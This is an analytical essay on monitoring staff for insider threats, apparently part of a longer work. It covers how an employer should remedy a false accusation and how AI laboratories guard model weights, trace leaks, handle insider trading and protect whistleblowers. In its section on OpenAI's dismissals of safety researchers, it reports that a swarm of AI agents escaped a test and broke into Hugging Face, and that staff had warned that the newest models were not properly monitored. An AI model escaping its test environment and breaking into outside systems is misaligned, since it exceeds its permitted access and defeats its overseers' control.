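Suppose that Maya Ortiz's employer has just learned from her team leader that she copied the 400 files for her successor.

The first thing to put right is her pay, which the employer should have continued from the day it suspended her. At a salary of $100,000 a year, a 30-day inquiry on full pay costs the employer about $8,200, while an unpaid suspension of 527 days would cost the employee about $144,000. The personnel department should make paid leave or other duties the default, and require a senior manager to give written reasons for any exception.

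Paying sidelined employees does not by itself make an inquiry quick, as Commerce Department staff found. Someone outside the security team, such as the general counsel, should therefore be responsible for the deadline and report overdue cases to the board. The FBI's lapsed monthly reports show why a named person needs to track deadlines. When the deadline passes, the employee returns to work unless that person approves a short extension.

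The manager who made the decision should then clear Maya's name in writing. The letter should explain what happened, for example "The team leader asked her to copy the files, and she broke no rule", because "We have closed the case" would leave colleagues to guess. It should go to Maya, who can show it to her next employer, and, with her agreement, to everyone who heard the accusation. If the company merely failed to prove theft, it should say that it found no breach and not invent an innocent explanation.

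Correcting the records takes longer because copies spread. The accusation against Maya may be in her personnel file, her manager's inbox, the vendor's alert history and a language model's summary of her past alerts. The privacy officer should keep a list of everyone who received it and ask each of them to confirm the correction. Sherry Chen's case passed through several offices and agencies, and a correction by one of them would not have reached the rest. Banks must keep suspicious activity reports secret, but they can send the authorities anything they later learn in the customer's favour.

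Compensation should cover lost pay with interest, pension contributions, leave and reasonable legal costs, and the employer should pay it within a month. The employer should charge it to the department that runs the detector, so that the department's budget reflects the detector's mistakes as well as its successes. Requiring the employee to resign in return for compensation, as the FBI did with Allen, defeats much of the purpose.

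Finally, the people who maintain the detector need to learn what went wrong. They should record Maya's alert as a false positive caused by a missing record of the handover, and remove her name. Deleting the case would protect her, but it would also destroy the evidence of the error. Her innocence should not exempt her from future monitoring. The maintainers should give the software a list of approved handovers, then rerun it on past data to see how many other alerts disappear and whether any of those had flagged known thefts.

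The team should also check a random sample of upheld accusations every month, because its list of mistakes will not include wrongly accused people who never appeal. If more than a few accusations based on one kind of alert turn out to be wrong, the company should stop taking adverse action on those alerts until it has found the cause. It should also reopen the earlier cases without waiting for complaints.

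## Monitoring staff at AI laboratories

If Maya Ortiz had really stolen the 400 files, her employer would have lost one project archive. An AI laboratory can lose far more if someone copies its most valuable asset, a model's weights, which are the numbers the model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the laboratory's safeguards, and the laboratory cannot get the copy back. Laboratories therefore have a better reason than most employers to monitor their staff. But the staff include safety researchers whose work involves talking to outsiders, which can look very much like leaking.

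### Which fears have come true

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an employee stealing the weights of a leading model. The best-known leaks of weights came from outside the companies, so monitoring the companies' own staff would not have prevented them. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and a copy was online within about a week. In January 2024 an employee of a customer of the French laboratory Mistral leaked one of Mistral's older models.

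Theft of methods is better documented. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors said Ding pasted confidential material about Google's AI chips and data centres into a notes program on a work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal account over about a year. The conversion helped hide the copying, so a simple rule about file downloads could have missed it. In a 2025 lawsuit, Elon Musk's company xAI accused a former engineer of copying confidential files before leaving for OpenAI.

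Outsiders also steal methods from AI laboratories. A hacker got into an OpenAI staff forum in 2023 and took details of the company's AI designs, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system*, which relays a New York Times report. An investigator who assumed that every stolen design came from an employee would have suspected innocent employees.

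At least one case of sabotage has been confirmed. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, acknowledged in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a model. An allegation of spying is much less certain. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) mentions the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room, but no second source supports the claim, and an arrest does not establish guilt.

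Laboratory staff have also allegedly profited from secrets. Prosecutors charged a Google employee over bets on search trends. OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading*, a repost of a Wired report.

### How OpenAI looks for leakers

OpenAI has an insider-risk team meant to stop staff from sharing secrets such as model weights with outsiders. In *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*, Zafar relays a report by the technology news site The Information that the company had dismissed some of the team's members. OpenAI confirmed to The Information that it had made changes to the team.

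The account of how OpenAI traces leaks is weaker because it relies on one unnamed person, cited in Palazzolo's *To catch leakers, OpenAI security staff use a custom ChatGPT*, another report for The Information. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, security staff give the text of published articles about the company's internal affairs to a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents, emails and workplace messages. The program looks for files or channels that contain the published information and lists who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

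Starting from a particular leak is sound because it narrows the suspects before anyone weighs the evidence against them. However, a list of people who opened the leaked documents can mislead. For example, an article might contain three secrets from three documents, which 40, 60 and 25 people have opened. If only two people opened all three, they would look guilty. But if the journalist had three sources, the overlap would not be evidence against them, and they would probably be managers who read everything. The list will also omit anyone who heard the secrets in a meeting.

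OpenAI could test the method on articles whose sources it already knows, such as those its press office briefed. If the program ranked the real source among the top five names for only 10 of 50 such articles, investigators would know not to rely much on a high ranking. The success rate for actual leaks would probably be even lower, because press officers may leave clearer traces than leakers do.

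### Bets and share sales

OpenAI's policy forbids staff to use its confidential information for personal gain, including on prediction markets. Briefly also reports that the data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades on OpenAI-related events since March 2023. Unusual Whales looked at the age of each account, its trading history and the size of the bet. A new account with one large bet on a launch date could belong to an employee, or to somebody who opened it to bet on a rumour, so the 60 wallets are only leads.

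Share trading is now a bigger problem for Anthropic, which filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. According to InsiderPrint's *Anthropic Goes Public. Now Its Safety Promise Goes on Trial* (2026), the shares were priced at $83 and first traded at $111.50. US public companies must disclose whether they have an insider-trading policy, and file it if they do. These policies commonly bar trading for a period before financial results and require some staff to get permission before they trade.

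The usual surveillance rule, which flags purchases or sales shortly before a price-moving announcement, would work badly at a laboratory. Suppose a company makes 50 such announcements a year, spread evenly over about 250 trading days. Every trade would then fall within five trading days of the next announcement, so a rule with a five-day window would flag every employee who traded. Many staff will also sell at the first opportunity after their company goes public, to pay tax or buy a house, so a sale at that point is almost no evidence of wrongdoing.

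Prearranged selling avoids most false alarms about employees' share sales. An employee who has no inside information writes a plan to sell, say, 200 shares on the first of every month. The sales begin after a compulsory delay, and the employee then has no say in their timing. The compliance team can ignore those sales and look closely at the few trades outside a plan.

A laboratory's secrets can also move other companies' shares. In 2024 a jury found Matthew Panuwat, an employee of the drug company Medivation, liable for insider trading for using news of his employer's takeover to bet on a similar company. An engineer who knows that a new model will compete with a software firm could face the same accusation for selling that firm's shares. The policy should name this risk, because staff may not be aware of it.

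### Dismissed for alleged leaks

In 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to The Information. Silicon UK, which repeated the report, noted that it was not clear what they had allegedly leaked. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* adds that Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had taken part in a failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman.

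On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that June, Aschenbrenner said the alleged leak was a document about safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He said he had first removed the sensitive parts, and that sharing documents this way was normal at the company. He also said OpenAI had told him that he was dismissed, rather than given a warning, partly because of an earlier memo to the board about weak security. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal. Outsiders cannot tell who was right without seeing the document and the rules in force when he sent it.

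A larger dispute began around 1 October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety. That summer, a swarm of the company's AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact, and Balesni also worked on the investigation (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over ‘abrupt’ firing of safety team members*).

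OpenAI's first statement accused the three researchers of handling sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that the company had checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety group Redwood Research. This account seems to come from the Wall Street Journal. Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*.

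Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on 8 October with *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies that addresses several allegations and rumours.

| Allegation or rumour | Their answer |
|---|---|
| Leaking to The Information about model designs that would be harder to monitor | None of them was the source, and the article damaged their own work |
| Korbak's contact with METR | It was his job, and the company was writing its rules during the investigation |
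| Balesni's contact with outside groups | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details first |
| Wang opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes |
| Sharing a board-level memo | Nobody had put this to them |

OpenAI stood by its decision to fire three safety researchers. It said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company also wrote on X that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI gave no specifics, so outsiders cannot tell whether the researchers were wrongly accused. Nobody has reported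 that a software alert started the inquiry.

Some of the reported evidence is easier to judge. Many security-minded people use disappearing messages in every chat. If 80% of leakers and 50% of innocent safety researchers did so, the setting would be weak evidence of leaking, with a likelihood ratio of 1.6. Records could largely settle Wang's case. A log would correctly show that she opened an executive's email, but if her account is right, the IT department also has her request to remove the access and the executive has her message reporting the mistake.

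If the researchers' account is accurate, the procedure was poor. Korbak said that OpenAI told him its reason but did not put it in writing, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. The board memo was a clear failure, because people cannot answer an allegation they have not been told about. American law probably did not require OpenAI to do better, but the company could have given each researcher a specific written charge without revealing how it had investigated.

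On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI what the three had shared and with whom, and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for talking to safety groups. They wanted answers by 13 November.

### The numbers for a laboratory of 5,000

A laboratory that monitors everybody should expect most of its suspects to be innocent. Suppose it has 5,000 staff, five of whom are offenders, which is twice the highest base rate that Greitzer and Ferryman assume for real workforces. If the detector flags 80% of offenders and 5% of innocent staff, it raises alerts about four offenders and 250 innocent people. If a review then upholds 90% of the correct alerts and 5% of the false ones, about 16 people remain under suspicion, 12 or 13 of them innocent.

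Two good checks have raised the chance of guilt from 0.1% to about 22%, but this example assumes very good reviewers. If they instead upheld half of the false alerts, about as often as very experienced radiologists followed a wrong suggestion, 125 innocent people would remain and only 3% of the suspects would be guilty.

The 5% false-positive rate is also optimistic. The Oxford team's detector flagged most of the staff at two of the three companies that tried it. Even at 5%, if the laboratory runs the detector every month and its errors are independent, it will flag about 46% of innocent staff at least once within a year.

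If the laboratory monitors only the 300 people with access to the weights, the result depends on how many of the offenders are among them.

| Group monitored | Offenders in group | Correct alerts | False alerts | Innocent people left after review | Chance that a remaining suspect is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 staff | 5 | 4 | 250 | 12.5 | 22% |
| 300 with access | 0.3 (same rate as all staff) | 0.24 | 15 | 0.75 | 22% |
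| 300 with access | 1 | 0.8 | 15 | 0.75 | 49% |
| 300 with access | 5 | 4 | 15 | 0.74 | 83% |

If people with access are no more likely to offend than anyone else, monitoring only them does not make an alert more reliable, but it does reduce the number of innocent people left under suspicion from 12 or 13 to less than one. Alerts become more reliable only if offenders are concentrated among people with access. That is plausible for theft of model weights, since a thief needs access, but much less plausible for leaks to journalists, because almost any employee may know something worth leaking.

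### Do catastrophic stakes justify a low threshold?

Security officials may argue that a laboratory should accept many false alarms because one theft of weights could be a disaster. The argument has a simple mathematical form. Let p be the chance that a flagged person is an offender, B the harm that a step would prevent if so, and C the harm that the step would do to an innocent person. The step is worth taking if:

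p × B > (1 − p) × C

If stolen weights would do $10 billion of harm and a wrongful dismissal does $1 million, dismissing an employee is worthwhile whenever the chance that they are an offender is above about 1 in 10,000. In the example above, each of the 5,000 employees has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an offender before any monitoring begins, so by this reasoning the laboratory should dismiss them all.

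B should be the extra harm that a step prevents compared with a milder one, so B for dismissal is not the whole $10 billion. Suspending someone's access to the weights during an inquiry prevents almost as much theft as dismissing them, because a person without access can't copy the weights. Dismissal adds very little protection and may reduce it, because a dismissed engineer still knows the laboratory's methods, and has a grievance and perhaps an offer from a rival.

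A laboratory cannot recall stolen model weights, but it can restore an innocent engineer's access within days. It should therefore be quick to act on weak evidence by checking a log, asking for a second approval, or pausing access on full pay, all of which do little harm if done quietly. The size of the possible theft is not evidence that a particular employee was going to commit it, so a public accusation or a dismissal, which does lasting harm, needs stronger evidence.

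A low threshold can also overwhelm the investigators. For example, a high threshold might flag 3 of the 5 offenders and 47 innocent people, while a low one flags all 5 offenders and 995 innocent people. If the laboratory can properly investigate only 50 people, it can examine everyone flagged at the high threshold, including the 3 offenders. At the low threshold, 50 names picked at random would include an average of 0.25 offenders. If the laboratory instead started with the highest scores, it would examine the same 50 people as before and leave the other 950 under suspicion without investigating them.

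A laboratory that makes false accusations also loses staff it can't easily replace. If half of the 12 or 13 innocent people in the example left, the laboratory would lose about six people for every three or four offenders it caught, and their colleagues would notice. Korbak and colleagues write that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but the danger is real. According to Casar's letter, which cites the New York Times, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly in testing. Making staff afraid to give such warnings makes a disaster more likely, so the catastrophic-stakes argument also counts against careless accusations.

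### Limiting access instead of suspecting people

Access controls reduce the opportunity for theft without accusing anyone. The simplest is to give fewer people access to the model weights. If one employee in 1,000 is an offender, a group of 300 has a 26% chance of containing at least one, and a group of 30 has a 3% chance. Cutting the group from 300 to 30 therefore removes nearly nine-tenths of the risk. The detector and review in the example catch only 72% of offenders (80% × 90%), and some of those may have copied the weights before anyone stops them.

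The estimate assumes that the 30 who keep access are no more likely to offend than the rest and that nobody else can borrow their accounts. Restricting access also slows research, because researchers without access must ask someone to run experiments for them.

Two-person approval means that nobody can copy a model's weights alone. An engineer submits a request that states the purpose, and the system releases the file only after a second person approves it. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had adopted this control for its weights, along with limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Copying two terabytes of weights from one account limited to one gigabyte a day would take more than five years. An approver who receives 50 requests a day may stop reading them, and a thief may ask a friend to approve. The laboratory should therefore choose the approver at random and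 sometimes submit a bad request as a test.

The same control works against sabotage. If a second engineer has to review each change to the training code, a single intern will find it much harder to damage a model unnoticed.

Access logs record who opened what, in a form that administrators can't alter. They make it quicker to investigate a known theft and can clear people, though they prevent little by themselves. If the log shows that nobody used Maya's account on the night of a theft, she needs no further investigation unless there is reason to think the thief could avoid the log. However, a laboratory that feeds the same log to an anomaly detector will get false alerts again.

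SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that OpenAI also uses "tenting", which restricts information about a project to team members admitted to it, and that the company did so for its o1 model. Tenting makes leaks less likely and easier to trace. But safety researchers often need to compare several projects, and they can't warn anyone about dangers in projects they can't see. A laboratory could give a few safety staff access to every project and require them to record what they open.

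Wang's account shows how a weak access control can make someone a suspect. If access to the executive's email had expired automatically when the recruiting ended, she could not have opened the message. Measures like this do not stop someone from describing a method over dinner or betting on a launch date, so a laboratory will still need to investigate some leaks after they happen.

### Suspicion by nationality

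A person's origin is very weak evidence that they are a threat, but some security officials want to watch foreign staff more closely, especially those from China. They have some grounds for this, since Ding, a Chinese national, founded a company in China while working at Google, and the Chinese government can put pressure on employees' families.

The think tank MacroPolo estimated that 38% of leading AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China. Suppose that 1,750 of the laboratory's 5,000 staff were born in China and, as an extreme assumption, that four of the five offenders are among them. Chinese birth would then have a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. The chance that a Chinese-born employee was an offender would be about 1 in 440, so more than 99.7% of the group would be innocent. The alert in the example is stronger evidence, with a ratio of 16, and it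 concerns something the person did.

Suspecting staff because of their national origin can also produce evidence that seems to justify the suspicion. If a laboratory examines only its Chinese-born staff, every offender it finds will be Chinese-born, and a detector that learns from those cases will raise the scores of other Chinese-born staff. A single news story can lead to the same mistake. Free Press Journal describes the arrested OpenAI engineer as Saudi, but even if the allegation is true, it is no reason to suspect other Saudi engineers.

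The US government tried a broader version of this with the Justice Department's China Initiative, which looked for economic espionage and concealed ties to China from 2018 to 2022. MIT Technology Review found that nearly 90% of the people charged were of Chinese heritage, and that only about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by late 2021. Some cases were still open, so the final share may be higher. Yu Xie and colleagues later surveyed about 1,300 US-based scientists of Chinese descent, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. A laboratory that treated its Chinese staff as suspects could drive many of them to competitors, including some in China.

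Some checks on citizenship may be compulsory. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that the Commerce Department told Anthropic in June 2026 that its Mythos and Fable models needed export licences. US export law generally treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's country, so a laboratory may need a licence before it lets some staff work with certain files. Its lawyers should handle this as a licensing question and keep citizenship out of the detector and the reviewer's file. Employees under pressure from a foreign government should also be able to ask someone outside the security team for help without becoming suspects.

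### How a search for leakers finds whistleblowers

A whistleblower and a thief can leave the same records. For example, a safety researcher who believes that her laboratory has hidden a dangerous test result might open test reports from several projects one evening, copy them and send them to the California attorney general. The monitoring software would raise alerts for unusual access and an outside transfer. An analyst could then unmask her, and by morning her manager could know that she had reported the company. Anonymous reporting gives employees little protection if the security team can read their reports first.

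The law protects some of these disclosures. The main American statute is California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026. It protects whistleblowers whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or is creating a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If such an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the person who reported every month.

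The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects whistleblowers, and the AI Act extends it to people who report breaches of that act. The directive applies through national laws, so it mainly helps staff who work in Europe.

| Whom the employee tells | SB 53 | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| A manager, or a colleague with power to fix the problem | Protected | Protected |
| A public authority | Protected if it is the state attorney general or a federal authority | Protected if it is the competent authority |
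| An outside safety group | Not protected | Not protected in itself |
| The press or the public | Not protected | Protected only in limited cases, such as an imminent danger or a failure by the authorities to act |

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, reached a similar conclusion about California law after the OpenAI dismissals. Nolan quotes him as saying that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organisations, and that there probably should not be one. He did not say whether he thought the dismissals were right. His caution about a new law is reasonable, since almost anyone could call themselves a safety group and a rival could fund one. But OpenAI had invited METR in, so the question for Korbak is what the company had authorised him to tell METR. That depends on rules he says were still being written.

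Anthropic's public listing gives its staff another protection, because the Sarbanes–Oxley Act forbids public companies from retaliating against employees who report suspected securities fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. The Act might cover an employee who reports that the company has misled investors about its safety testing, but it might not cover the same report about a private laboratory.

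Company policies can go further than the law. The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy. It also ruled out non-disparagement agreements that would discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI said in October 2026 that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. That claim is hard to check when the company keeps its reasons for a dismissal secret. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would help staff and would also let the company prove a real breach.

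A laboratory can reduce the danger to whistleblowers by configuring its monitoring software to ignore messages to regulators and to the company's own reporting channel. This exemption would be of little use to someone stealing model weights, who would have to send them to a regulator or to the company itself. When a leak to the press concerns safety, a lawyer outside the security team should decide whether to trace it.

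### Proposals to vet laboratory staff

The US government already vets laboratory staff who need access to classified information, in the same way as other clearance holders. Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* proposed going much further, with security clearances, intense vetting, regular integrity tests and constant monitoring for people working on the most advanced AI. He had lost his job over an accusation of leaking, which he disputes, and published the essays two months after his dismissal became public.

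Official proposals have been milder. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told agencies to help AI developers protect themselves against insider threats and other dangers. Congress then used the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 to direct the Pentagon to write security requirements for its AI contractors that cover workforce risks. These requirements could lead to background checks, but only at Pentagon contractors.

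The federal measures that followed in 2026 have dealt mostly with models. Mills describes Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, as a voluntary framework for laboratories to work with federal agencies on national security assessments. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 18 September, would impose mandatory requirements. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, and that leading AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump on 29 September. By early December, the federal government had not required general vetting of laboratory staff.

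Requiring security clearances for laboratory staff would probably lead to something like continuous vetting. At the current rate of 1.13 actionable alerts per 100 people each quarter, 5,000 staff would produce about 226 alerts a year. Most would probably concern debts and arrests, and very few would relate to stealing weights. Checking only the 300 people with access to the weights would cut the number to about 14. US clearances are also normally open only to citizens, so the requirement would exclude many of the researchers whom laboratories most want to keep.

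The flagged person would lose some protection too, because the *Egan* decision gives courts little power to review a denied clearance. Any law that requires vetting should therefore limit it to people who can access the model weights, and give them a hearing before someone independent of the investigators, as contractors already have.

### A programme for a laboratory

A laboratory starting from nothing could take these steps in order, since the early ones reduce the number of people it will later have to suspect.

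1. Cut the number of people who can reach the weights, and make every grant of access expire. In the example, going from 300 people to 30 removes nearly nine-tenths of the risk. The Department of Energy also prevented most of its likely false positives by testing fewer people.

2. Require a second person's approval to copy weights or change a training run, and limit how fast data can leave. Ding's uploads continued for about a year, and a block on sending work files to personal accounts might have stopped them on the first day.

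3. Write down what staff may share with outside safety groups, and name the person who approves exceptions. Aschenbrenner, Korbak and Balesni all said that they had followed the practice of the time. A written rule would have made that easier to check.

4. Set up protected reporting channels before switching on any leak detection, and keep the security team out of them. SB 53 already requires the largest developers to have an anonymous channel.

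5. Ask staff to declare prediction-market accounts and use prearranged plans to sell shares. With frequent announcements, a rule that looks for trades before news would flag nearly every employee who traded.

6. Test any detector on the people with access to the weights, using staged thefts, and take no action against anyone during the trial. The Oxford trials show how many ordinary employees an untuned detector can flag.

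7. Treat a real alert as the start of the triage described earlier. If the risk is serious, pause the person's access on full pay and tell colleagues nothing. Even after a good review, about 78% of the remaining suspects in the 5,000-person example are innocent.

8. Before any dismissal, give the person a written charge that is specific enough to answer, and let someone outside the security team decide. Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that they never had the chance to answer the rumour about the board memo.

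9. Report to the board every quarter how many alerts the team received, how many people it investigated, how many it cleared and how long each case took, with a breakdown by national origin. The Commerce Department's security unit went years without tracking how many of its allegations it had confirmed, and its managers did not see what was going wrong.
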